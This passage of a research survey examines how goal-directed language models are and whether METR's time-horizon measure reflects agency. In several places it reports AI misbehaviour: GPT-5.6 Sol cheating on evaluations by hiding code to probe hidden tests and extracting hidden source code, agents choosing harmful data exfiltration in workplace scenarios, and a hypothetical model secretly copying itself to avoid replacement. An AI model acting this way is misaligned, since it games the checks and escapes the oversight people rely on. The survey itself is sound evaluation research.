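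The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. The ranking was also similar in a test where a 15-block tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern there. These similar rankings suggest that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measured abilities allowed.

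The method assumes that a model can combine the small tasks into the large one. The logs mostly support this assumption, although on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A more serious limitation for forecasting is that the results exclude reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The experimenters tried some, but the models kept making up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

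### A model in a maze

A system that is able to do a task can fail through low effort, but it can also fail while pursuing its goal faithfully, because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this second kind of failure by examining both the internal states and the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI.

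The model was given a square grid drawn in text, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its steps lay on a shortest route to the goal, and on the largest, 78.7% did. In the mazes, 66.6% did.

The experimenters then changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected, rotated and transposed them, and swapped the starting square with the goal. These changes made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A system that had only learned to drift toward the lower right, for example, would have done worse on many of the altered grids.

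Other changes did affect the model's behavior. In one set of grids, the model had to collect a key to get past a locked door, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its steps were still optimal, but 75% of the wasted ones were toward the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. A system indifferent to the key should take that route about half the time, but the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competes with the instructions.

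To find out how the model represented the grid, the experimenters trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It recovered the walls poorly, but even on the largest grids it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. When the experimenters judged the model's steps against this decoded map, an average of 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid turned out to be right. If the model chose its steps using this map, more than half of its mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

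That figure probably makes the model look more consistent than it is. On an open grid with the goal off to one corner, two of the four possible moves are correct, so a mistaken step will often match a slightly wrong map by luck. There is also little evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. When the experimenters edited a single layer of the model's activity at the places in the text where they had probed it, its choices did not change. Its choices changed only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the chosen move.

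A second kind of probe tested for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves. Before the model began its written reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but worse at predicting long sequences. The model therefore seems to have some rough plan that extends beyond the next step, though 7.3% accuracy is far too low to read off a plan and rely on it.

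Arghal and colleagues studied one small model on grids it could see in full. They chose full visibility partly because language-model agents, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of a grid, and often returned to places they had already visited. Most work outside a laboratory also involves incomplete information.

### Choices that fit a single scale

In both of these experiments, the goal came from the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had supplied. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

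They then tested whether one set of numbers could account for all of a model's choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more the chooser prefers it. Since models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome's utility vary randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

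where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

No set of utilities can fit preferences that form a circle, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. If coin flips decided every comparison, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a circle. For the largest models, the share was below 1%. In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, as an ideal goal-seeker would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the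 time.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. They take this to mean that many comparisons reveal values that direct questions miss. But it could equally mean that the model answers different kinds of question differently, in which case it is unclear why the forced choices should count as its real values.

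Averaging over the two orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option will choose x every time in one order and never in the other, so after averaging it will appear indifferent between x and y, even though its answers depend entirely on the order. This is a smaller problem for larger models, which were more consistent across such variations, but a good fit still doesn't prove that wording has no effect.

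Wording clearly matters in other experiments, as it did for the small models in Smolin and Wilder's study of beliefs. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language-model agents ordinary workplace scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful. In one, a system that summarizes patient records is falling behind in an overwhelmed hospital and has a tool that could send the records to an outside server. How often the agents chose a harmful action depended strongly on the persona the prompt gave them and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real. Changing the random sampling settings made little difference. Chen and colleagues did not fit utilities, so their results don't directly contradict Mazeika's, but values that change with the persona don't reliably predict what a system will do under a new one.

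Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to utility engineering as a whole, which they class with questionnaires. They point out that psychologists accept a questionnaire on extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts. For language models, researchers would have to show that a model's answers about a described situation match what it does when it meets that situation inside a scaffold. They contrast a question that tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself with the situation of an agent that is about to be replaced. The agent would receive the news in one cheerful email about an upgrade, among others about lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and gossip about a rival's paper. No one would ask whether it wanted to escape, so it would have to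 notice that the email concerned it, think of copying itself and carry out the steps.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question open, but their objection limits what the utility results can support. The choices show that large models rank outcomes in a fairly orderly way when asked. A system could do that without acting to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, just as a person can have firm opinions about foreign elections and do nothing about them. Different models' rankings also became more alike as the models grew more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to shared training text. On the role-play account, one would expect this convergence if the models were all portraying similar characters.

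### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, and a muddled one should go wrong in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to classify the errors of language models. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

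error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its average result is correct and all of the error comes from variance.

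Suppose two models write code for a task with four tests, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A consistent model always passes the same two tests and fails the other two, while an erratic model passes each test half the time. Both fail 50% of tests on average. The consistent model's results don't vary, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic model's average result on each test is 0.5, so bias² is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so variance makes up half of its error and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Rerunning the erratic model may well turn a failed test into a pass, but rerunning the consistent model won't change its results.

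The experiments, from the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the programming problems, o3-mini's errors started out the most consistent and lost consistency fastest as the number of actions grew.

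Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the experimenters also compared attempts at the same question, dividing each model's attempts at its median reasoning length for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made most models' errors slightly more consistent. Averaging many answers to the same question also made errors more consistent, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But it can't undo a mistake an agent has already made, such as deleting a file.

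The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their consistency stayed about the same or fell slightly. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of very capable AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the deliberate pursuit of a plan.

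RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue anything effectively, but under the paper's definition, a model that almost never fails can be extremely incoherent. If a model passes a test 99% of the time, its bias² is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.0099, so 99% of its error counts as "incoherent". A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. RobertM also argued that a small model that can't follow the path down the valley is incapable, not misaligned, and that the results for size tended to contradict the paper's main claim. In another family of models, Gemma 3, errors became more consistent as size increased on four of five groups of questions.

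In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship with model size inconsistent and the result for task length the most robust. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, defended the rest. He argued that if nearly all of a powerful model's error is variance, any unintended goal it pursues will differ from run to run, which is much better than the reverse. He also expects measured trends in errors to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

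*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that errors scatter more in longer attempts but suggests that the questions could explain the correlation. For many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can be made to lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more no matter who made them, and comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The objection matters less to a forecaster than to someone studying how models work, because long attempts produce scattered errors either way.

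The study's main limitation for a question about agency is that it compares separate runs. If twenty programmers each chose a different unsuitable design and carried it through, they would have high variance as a group, even though each of them pursued one goal from beginning to end. A language-model agent could similarly settle on an aim early in a run, partly by chance, and then stick to it. Hägele and colleagues did not measure whether errors within one run point in the same direction, which is the kind of consistency that matters when a system works alone for a week. They also chose tasks with well-defined correct answers. Hägele and colleagues expect that where developers have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, bias will become the larger part of the error as models improve, because a better model will do the wrong thing more reliably.

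### Which meanings of "agent" the results support

All of these systems meet the loose textbook definition of an agent, since they take in information and act on it. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The best evidence that a language model meets this definition comes from the key-and-door test, where GPT-OSS-20B always collected the key when it was useful and left it alone in 83% of runs when it wasn't. The model mostly adjusted as the definition requires, provided that reading a new grid counts as being informed of the change.

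For forecasting, a language model counts as pursuing a goal to the extent that assuming the goal predicts its behaviour. How well it does so depends on the length and difficulty of the task. Assuming that GPT-OSS-20B wanted to reach the goal square would have predicted its steps very well on a small grid but only moderately well in a maze. Assuming that it also liked keys would have improved the predictions slightly. The block-stacking models are also only partly predictable in this way. They do what the user asked, but they stop checking sooner than someone who cared about the result would. All these models are therefore agents to some degree, and their stable order across tasks suggests that the degree is a real property of each model.

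The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more goal-directed. They do state more orderly preferences. The two highest-scoring models in Everitt and colleagues' tests were among the newest, but how well a model performed was only weakly related to how fully it used its abilities. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors were not reliably more consistent, and that errors became less consistent as tasks got longer. A forecaster can reasonably expect a stronger model to be more consistent on a short question. Extending that to long tasks is riskier, because stronger models are also given longer tasks, which can offset the gain in consistency.

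The four main experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, and only two included models trained to reason at length. Developers have since applied much more reinforcement learning to long tasks, which is the kind of training most likely to change these results. Incidents and stress tests provide some evidence about newer systems, but how often a system misbehaves does not show how steadily it pursues a goal.

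## What does the time horizon measure, and is it a measure of agency?

Forecasters who want to know how long an AI system can work unaided usually look at its time horizon. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since estimated it for more than 30 models. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours may spend only minutes on a task that takes a person 12 hours. A rising time horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models can stick to a job for longer.

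### How METR calculates it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 were software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours. They timed professionals with about five years' experience on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The researchers had no successful attempts for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

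Each model then tried each task about eight times, inside a scaffold, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where the software produced a graded score, such as a program's speed, the model had to reach a human standard to succeed. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which makes β about 1. On that curve, the model succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks.

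GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but it takes the figure from another news outlet.

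### Longer tasks are also harder

One of the shortest tasks in the original set takes a person three seconds. The task is to pick out the shell script (a list of commands for the computer to run) from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". Anyone who knows that the names of shell scripts usually end in ".sh" can answer at once.

One of the eight-hour tasks gives the model a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The model has to make it about 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip, without breaking anything the original could do. This takes many more steps than the shell-script question, because the model has to find the slow parts, write kernels for them, correct the errors, and check that the results still match. It also takes knowledge that many programmers lack. A model might fail because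 one step out of a hundred went wrong, or because it could not write a working kernel however often it tried. In METR's curve, both count only as failures on an eight-hour task.

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Three hundred shell-script questions in a row would take a person 15 minutes, but a model that can answer one can presumably answer nearly all of them. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought human time was a flawed basis for measuring their difficulty. AI systems have failed some tasks that people do in seconds, such as simple spatial puzzles, and computers almost instantly finish calculations that would take people a long time. Within METR's tasks, though, human time is a useful guide to difficulty. The average success rate across models falls fairly regularly as tasks get longer, and human time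 accounts for about 80% of the variation in it.

### A constant rate of failure

A person who can do one day's work can usually do two, so it is puzzling that a model might manage an eight-hour task and not a 16-hour one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation. Suppose that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole, and that the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

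P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

The 50% time horizon is the model's half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. For example, a model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also fixes the ratio between horizons at different levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. This prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but has become less accurate for later models. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, and METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which is about 0.09 times as long.

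| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had a very wide margin of error, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But with a constant failure rate, even the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the measured one. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to fail more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its success on long ones. At 19 hours, four times its 50% horizon, a constant rate predicts 6% success, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, predicts about 31%.

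### Does a model grow more reliable as it works?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves cannot support the conclusion that the rate of failure falls during a task, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Ord drew roughly that conclusion in 2026, when he withdrew the constant rate and wrote that hazard rates (the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far) "systematically decline as the task goes on". The rate might fall because a model that gets through the start of a task has understood what the user wants.

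Suppose that half of the tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Its failure rate is constant within each task. It completes 96% of the easy one-hour tasks and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 73%. At four hours, it completes 84% and 6%, for an average of 45%. At 16 hours, it completes half of the easy tasks and practically none of the hard ones, for an average of 25%. If the average had fallen at a constant rate from 73% at one hour, it would be less than 1% at 16 hours. It falls more slowly because nearly all of the model's successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, but someone who saw only the averages would think that the model had become more reliable as it worked.

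Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task, because both give it two hours in which to fail. In the example above, both probabilities are 58%. In METR's older data, the five most advanced models succeeded in both runs more often than this rule predicts. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that requiring success in all four of four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, whereas constant failure rates would shorten it by a factor of four.

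At face value, these results mean that the chance of failure rises during a task, the opposite of what the curves seemed to show. Zhao does not draw that conclusion. Runs that METR launched together may have shared a technical fault, although the result held when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The same pattern could also appear if human time is only a rough guide to difficulty. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

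The agreement between runs is informative even if the failure rate remains unsettled. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A model that fails a task in all eight runs probably lacks some skill the task needs, because if it were losing track of the goal at random moments, some runs should succeed. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors scatter more in longer attempts. Many of METR's tasks are presumably well within or well beyond a particular model's ability, and scatter would appear mainly on the tasks in between.

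### Small mistakes over many steps

Some long tasks are chains of steps that a model can do, and on these a slight gain in accuracy has a large effect. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99.5% to 99.9% would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, but the model could complete chains five times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress appear to slow when it has not. A forecaster who saw only the longer chains might infer that the model had become more determined, although only its accuracy on each step had changed.

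Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, to test whether they could carry out a plan without having to devise it. The models still failed when the task became long enough. They also became more likely to make mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. One error therefore makes the next more likely, so the steps are not independent, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above.

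We would expect this effect in a system that continues text, since text with several mistakes usually contains more. A person who cares about the result would treat a mistake as a reason to go back and check. Models that reasoned before answering were less affected, and could also carry out much longer tasks in one go. Their reasoning resembles what an agent does when a first attempt fails only if it works by catching errors rather than preventing them.

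Kwa and colleagues found more direct evidence of recovery when they read a sample of failed runs. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets are not directly comparable because o1's failures came from harder tasks, but half of o1's failures still look like the low effort that Everitt and colleagues measured with blocks.

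In METR's data, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes, but he noted that the figures combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve as combining easy and hard tasks does.

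### How precise are the largest values?

METR's method needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks METR had. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives two reasons for the noise. The task set contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR has more often had to guess how long the long ones take a person. METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable on that set.

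The choice of statistical analysis affects the estimated time horizon more as fewer tasks remain that are hard for the models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, and those of older ones by less.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June, it concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

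How evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model attempts ten four-hour tasks, completes four honestly, fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards those runs. The first figure would suggest a 50% horizon below four hours, and the other two would suggest one above four hours. METR also suspects that how often models cheat depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model.

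### Tests and ordinary work

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the particular task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a few real problems in METR's own software as the programmers who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as one would predict from the contractors' times, but less often than one would predict from the maintainers' times. The same model could therefore have a time horizon of several hours when compared with a newcomer and well under an hour when compared with an expert on that code. Kwa and colleagues also found evidence that horizons differ by a large factor between kinds of work.

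Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Software scores every result, no other agents take part, and few tasks limit the resources a model can use or penalize mistakes severely. Several of the missing features would test agency in particular, because a system facing them has to decide what is worth doing and when a risk is acceptable. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences and scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

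OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in November 2026 that coding agents used by the company's research staff completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for launching the training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from a Russian technology site, also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

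If we fit the type of curve METR uses to OpenAI's results for two ranges of task length, using three and six hours to represent the ranges, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 20 minutes but the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI, about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times too high for OpenAI's work and 41 times too high for Google's.

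Part of that gap may arise because the two sets of times reflect different people's working speeds. If OpenAI's figures reflect how fast its own experts would work, the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about two-fold and seven-fold. Naam's comparison also relies on benchmark horizons that METR had not measured directly, so forecasters had inferred them from a general index of AI capability. His data still give good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that one can hand over in an office.

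The gap also appears where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR study, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training very fast, and the models could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that human work becomes the better value at a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The task had no pass mark, so a model had to keep finding new things worth trying, and people gained more from larger budgets than the models did.

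### Agency, reliability or skill?

A long time horizon does not require agency. Multiplying two 150-digit numbers by hand would take a person most of a day, but a simple program does it instantly without choosing anything. Language models also have measurable horizons when they cannot act. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's horizon when it answers without first writing out any reasoning. The estimate is in line with the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute found on mathematics alone. In such a test the model cannot try something, see it fail and try something else, so its horizon there must come from skill.

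In METR's main tests, a model can act repeatedly and respond to results, so agency can contribute to its success. GPT-4 repeated failed actions far more often than o1, which suggests that agency does contribute, since a system that changes its method after a failure will complete more long tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute the overall rise in time horizons partly to this ability to adapt, but also to better reasoning, better use of tools and greater reliability. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The agreement between repeated runs suggests that much of the difference between models is in which tasks they can do at all.

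A rising time horizon is therefore strong evidence that models are becoming more skilled and reliable, and weaker evidence that they are getting better at persisting by changing course. It is hardly evidence that they hold to their goals more firmly, because every task supplies the goal and usually a way to check progress toward it. Everitt and colleagues' measure would separate greater skill from firmer pursuit of a goal, because it compares what a model achieves with what its abilities allow. A model that learned to write better kernels could double its time horizon without making fuller use of its abilities.

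A model's time horizon and its agency can even move in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in a submission to find out about the tests. It took several steps towards a high score and found a way around an obstacle, which is more agent-like than failing the task. If METR counts that run as a failure, the model's time horizon goes down.

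## Should the time horizon be expected to grow faster than exponentially?

A forecaster who extends METR's measurements has to choose a curve. On an exponential curve, the time horizon always takes the same time to double, while on some superexponential curves the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite by a specific date. The choice hardly affects a forecast for next year, but it can move the forecast date of superintelligence by more than a decade.

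The growth rate of the time horizon would rise if AI started doing much of AI research. Some forecasters expect it to rise even without that, because they expect AI to eventually match people at tasks of any length and because they think long tasks all depend on the same few skills. Both reasons are based on how people work, so they are only as plausible as the assumption that language models are coming to work the same way.

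### An infinite time horizon

Suppose an AI can do everything a skilled person can do, at least as well, however long it takes the person. This AI doesn't fall behind at any task length, so in a sense its time horizon is infinite. A horizon that grows exponentially is always finite, even if it doubles every four months and so becomes about a billion times longer in ten years. If someone builds such an AI on some particular date, the horizon must therefore have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then.

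Kwa and colleagues made a version of this argument when they introduced the time horizon, and one of the paper's main authors still called it a good argument in a note on the measure's limitations published by METR (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a more concrete version. If an AI almost never failed at tasks that take a professional ten years, an exponential trend would still require four more doublings before it could do 160-year tasks, and it is hard to say what it would still have to learn.

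The argument assumes that AI will eventually match people at everything, including the long projects where persistence and changes of plan matter most, but it gives no reason to think that language models are on course to do so. If exponential growth can't produce such an AI, that could mean growth will speed up, but it could equally mean present methods won't produce one. A forecaster who agrees with Ruthenis that language models are a domain-limited approximation of general intelligence would draw the second conclusion.

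The argument that AGI needs an infinite time horizon is not, by itself, a reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who thought a ten-year horizon was enough, and is then persuaded that AGI needs an infinite one, has added a requirement and should expect AGI later, if anything. To expect it sooner, they would need a separate reason to think that doublings get easier. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, and then rise sharply. It considers such an abrupt change unlikely, so it expects the acceleration to show earlier.

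Matching people may also not require an infinite horizon on METR's definition. METR measures a task's length by how long it took the people who succeeded. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many able mathematicians had tried before him and failed, so a mathematician could not be relied on to prove it in that time. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten years would succeed at half of the tasks that take successful people that long. That may be more than any person could manage, so the AI might already be as capable as people in every respect.

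*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids this difficulty by measuring the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend points to human-level performance in roughly 2026 or 2027, with a lot of uncertainty. The measure can become infinite even if the model sometimes fails, as long as people fail more often at every length. But the people were new to their tasks, and METR notes that they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty, so beating them at every length would be a much smaller achievement than matching the best people.

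### Errors that cannot be undone

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, objects that an infinite horizon presupposes perfect reliability. An AI that completes 99% of million-year tasks must complete a smaller share of ten-million-year tasks, because a ten-million-year task could simply be ten million-year tasks in a row. At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing a chain of tasks falls to 50% after 69 steps, so this AI's 50% horizon would be finite, at 69 million years.

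In Ord's model, the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, so halving the rate of unrecoverable errors doubles the horizon. If developers reduced that rate by the same percentage every year, the horizon would grow exponentially, but no faster.

The AI Futures Project answers with a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, this programmer can make 100 attempts and hand in one that worked. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A programmer a million times faster would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt had less than a two-in-a-million chance. If success depends on luck in this way, greater speed can compensate for almost any error rate.

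That requires the programmer to recognise a successful attempt, which is easy when there are tests to run and hard when the task is to choose a research strategy. It also requires the attempts to be independent. METR's repeated runs of the same task mostly succeeded together or failed together, so if a model's first attempt fails, the next 99 may well fail for the same reason.

This agreement between runs suggests that models fail METR's tasks mainly because they lack skills. A capable enough model would eventually find every solution that people can find, so its time horizon could grow faster than exponentially. If models failed mostly through slips, we would expect exponential growth instead. Growth could therefore accelerate for a while, then slow to an exponential pace again once models have the skills and are limited only by slips.

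### Are long tasks all alike?

The second argument is based on how people work on long projects. Someone who spends a year replacing a hospital's booking system divides the work into parts and attempts one of them. If it succeeds, they go on to the next part, and if it fails, they try again or revise the overall plan. A two-month part goes through the same cycle on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project calls the abilities involved "long-horizon agency skills", which include making and revising plans, dividing up a task, sensing which approach is promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes.

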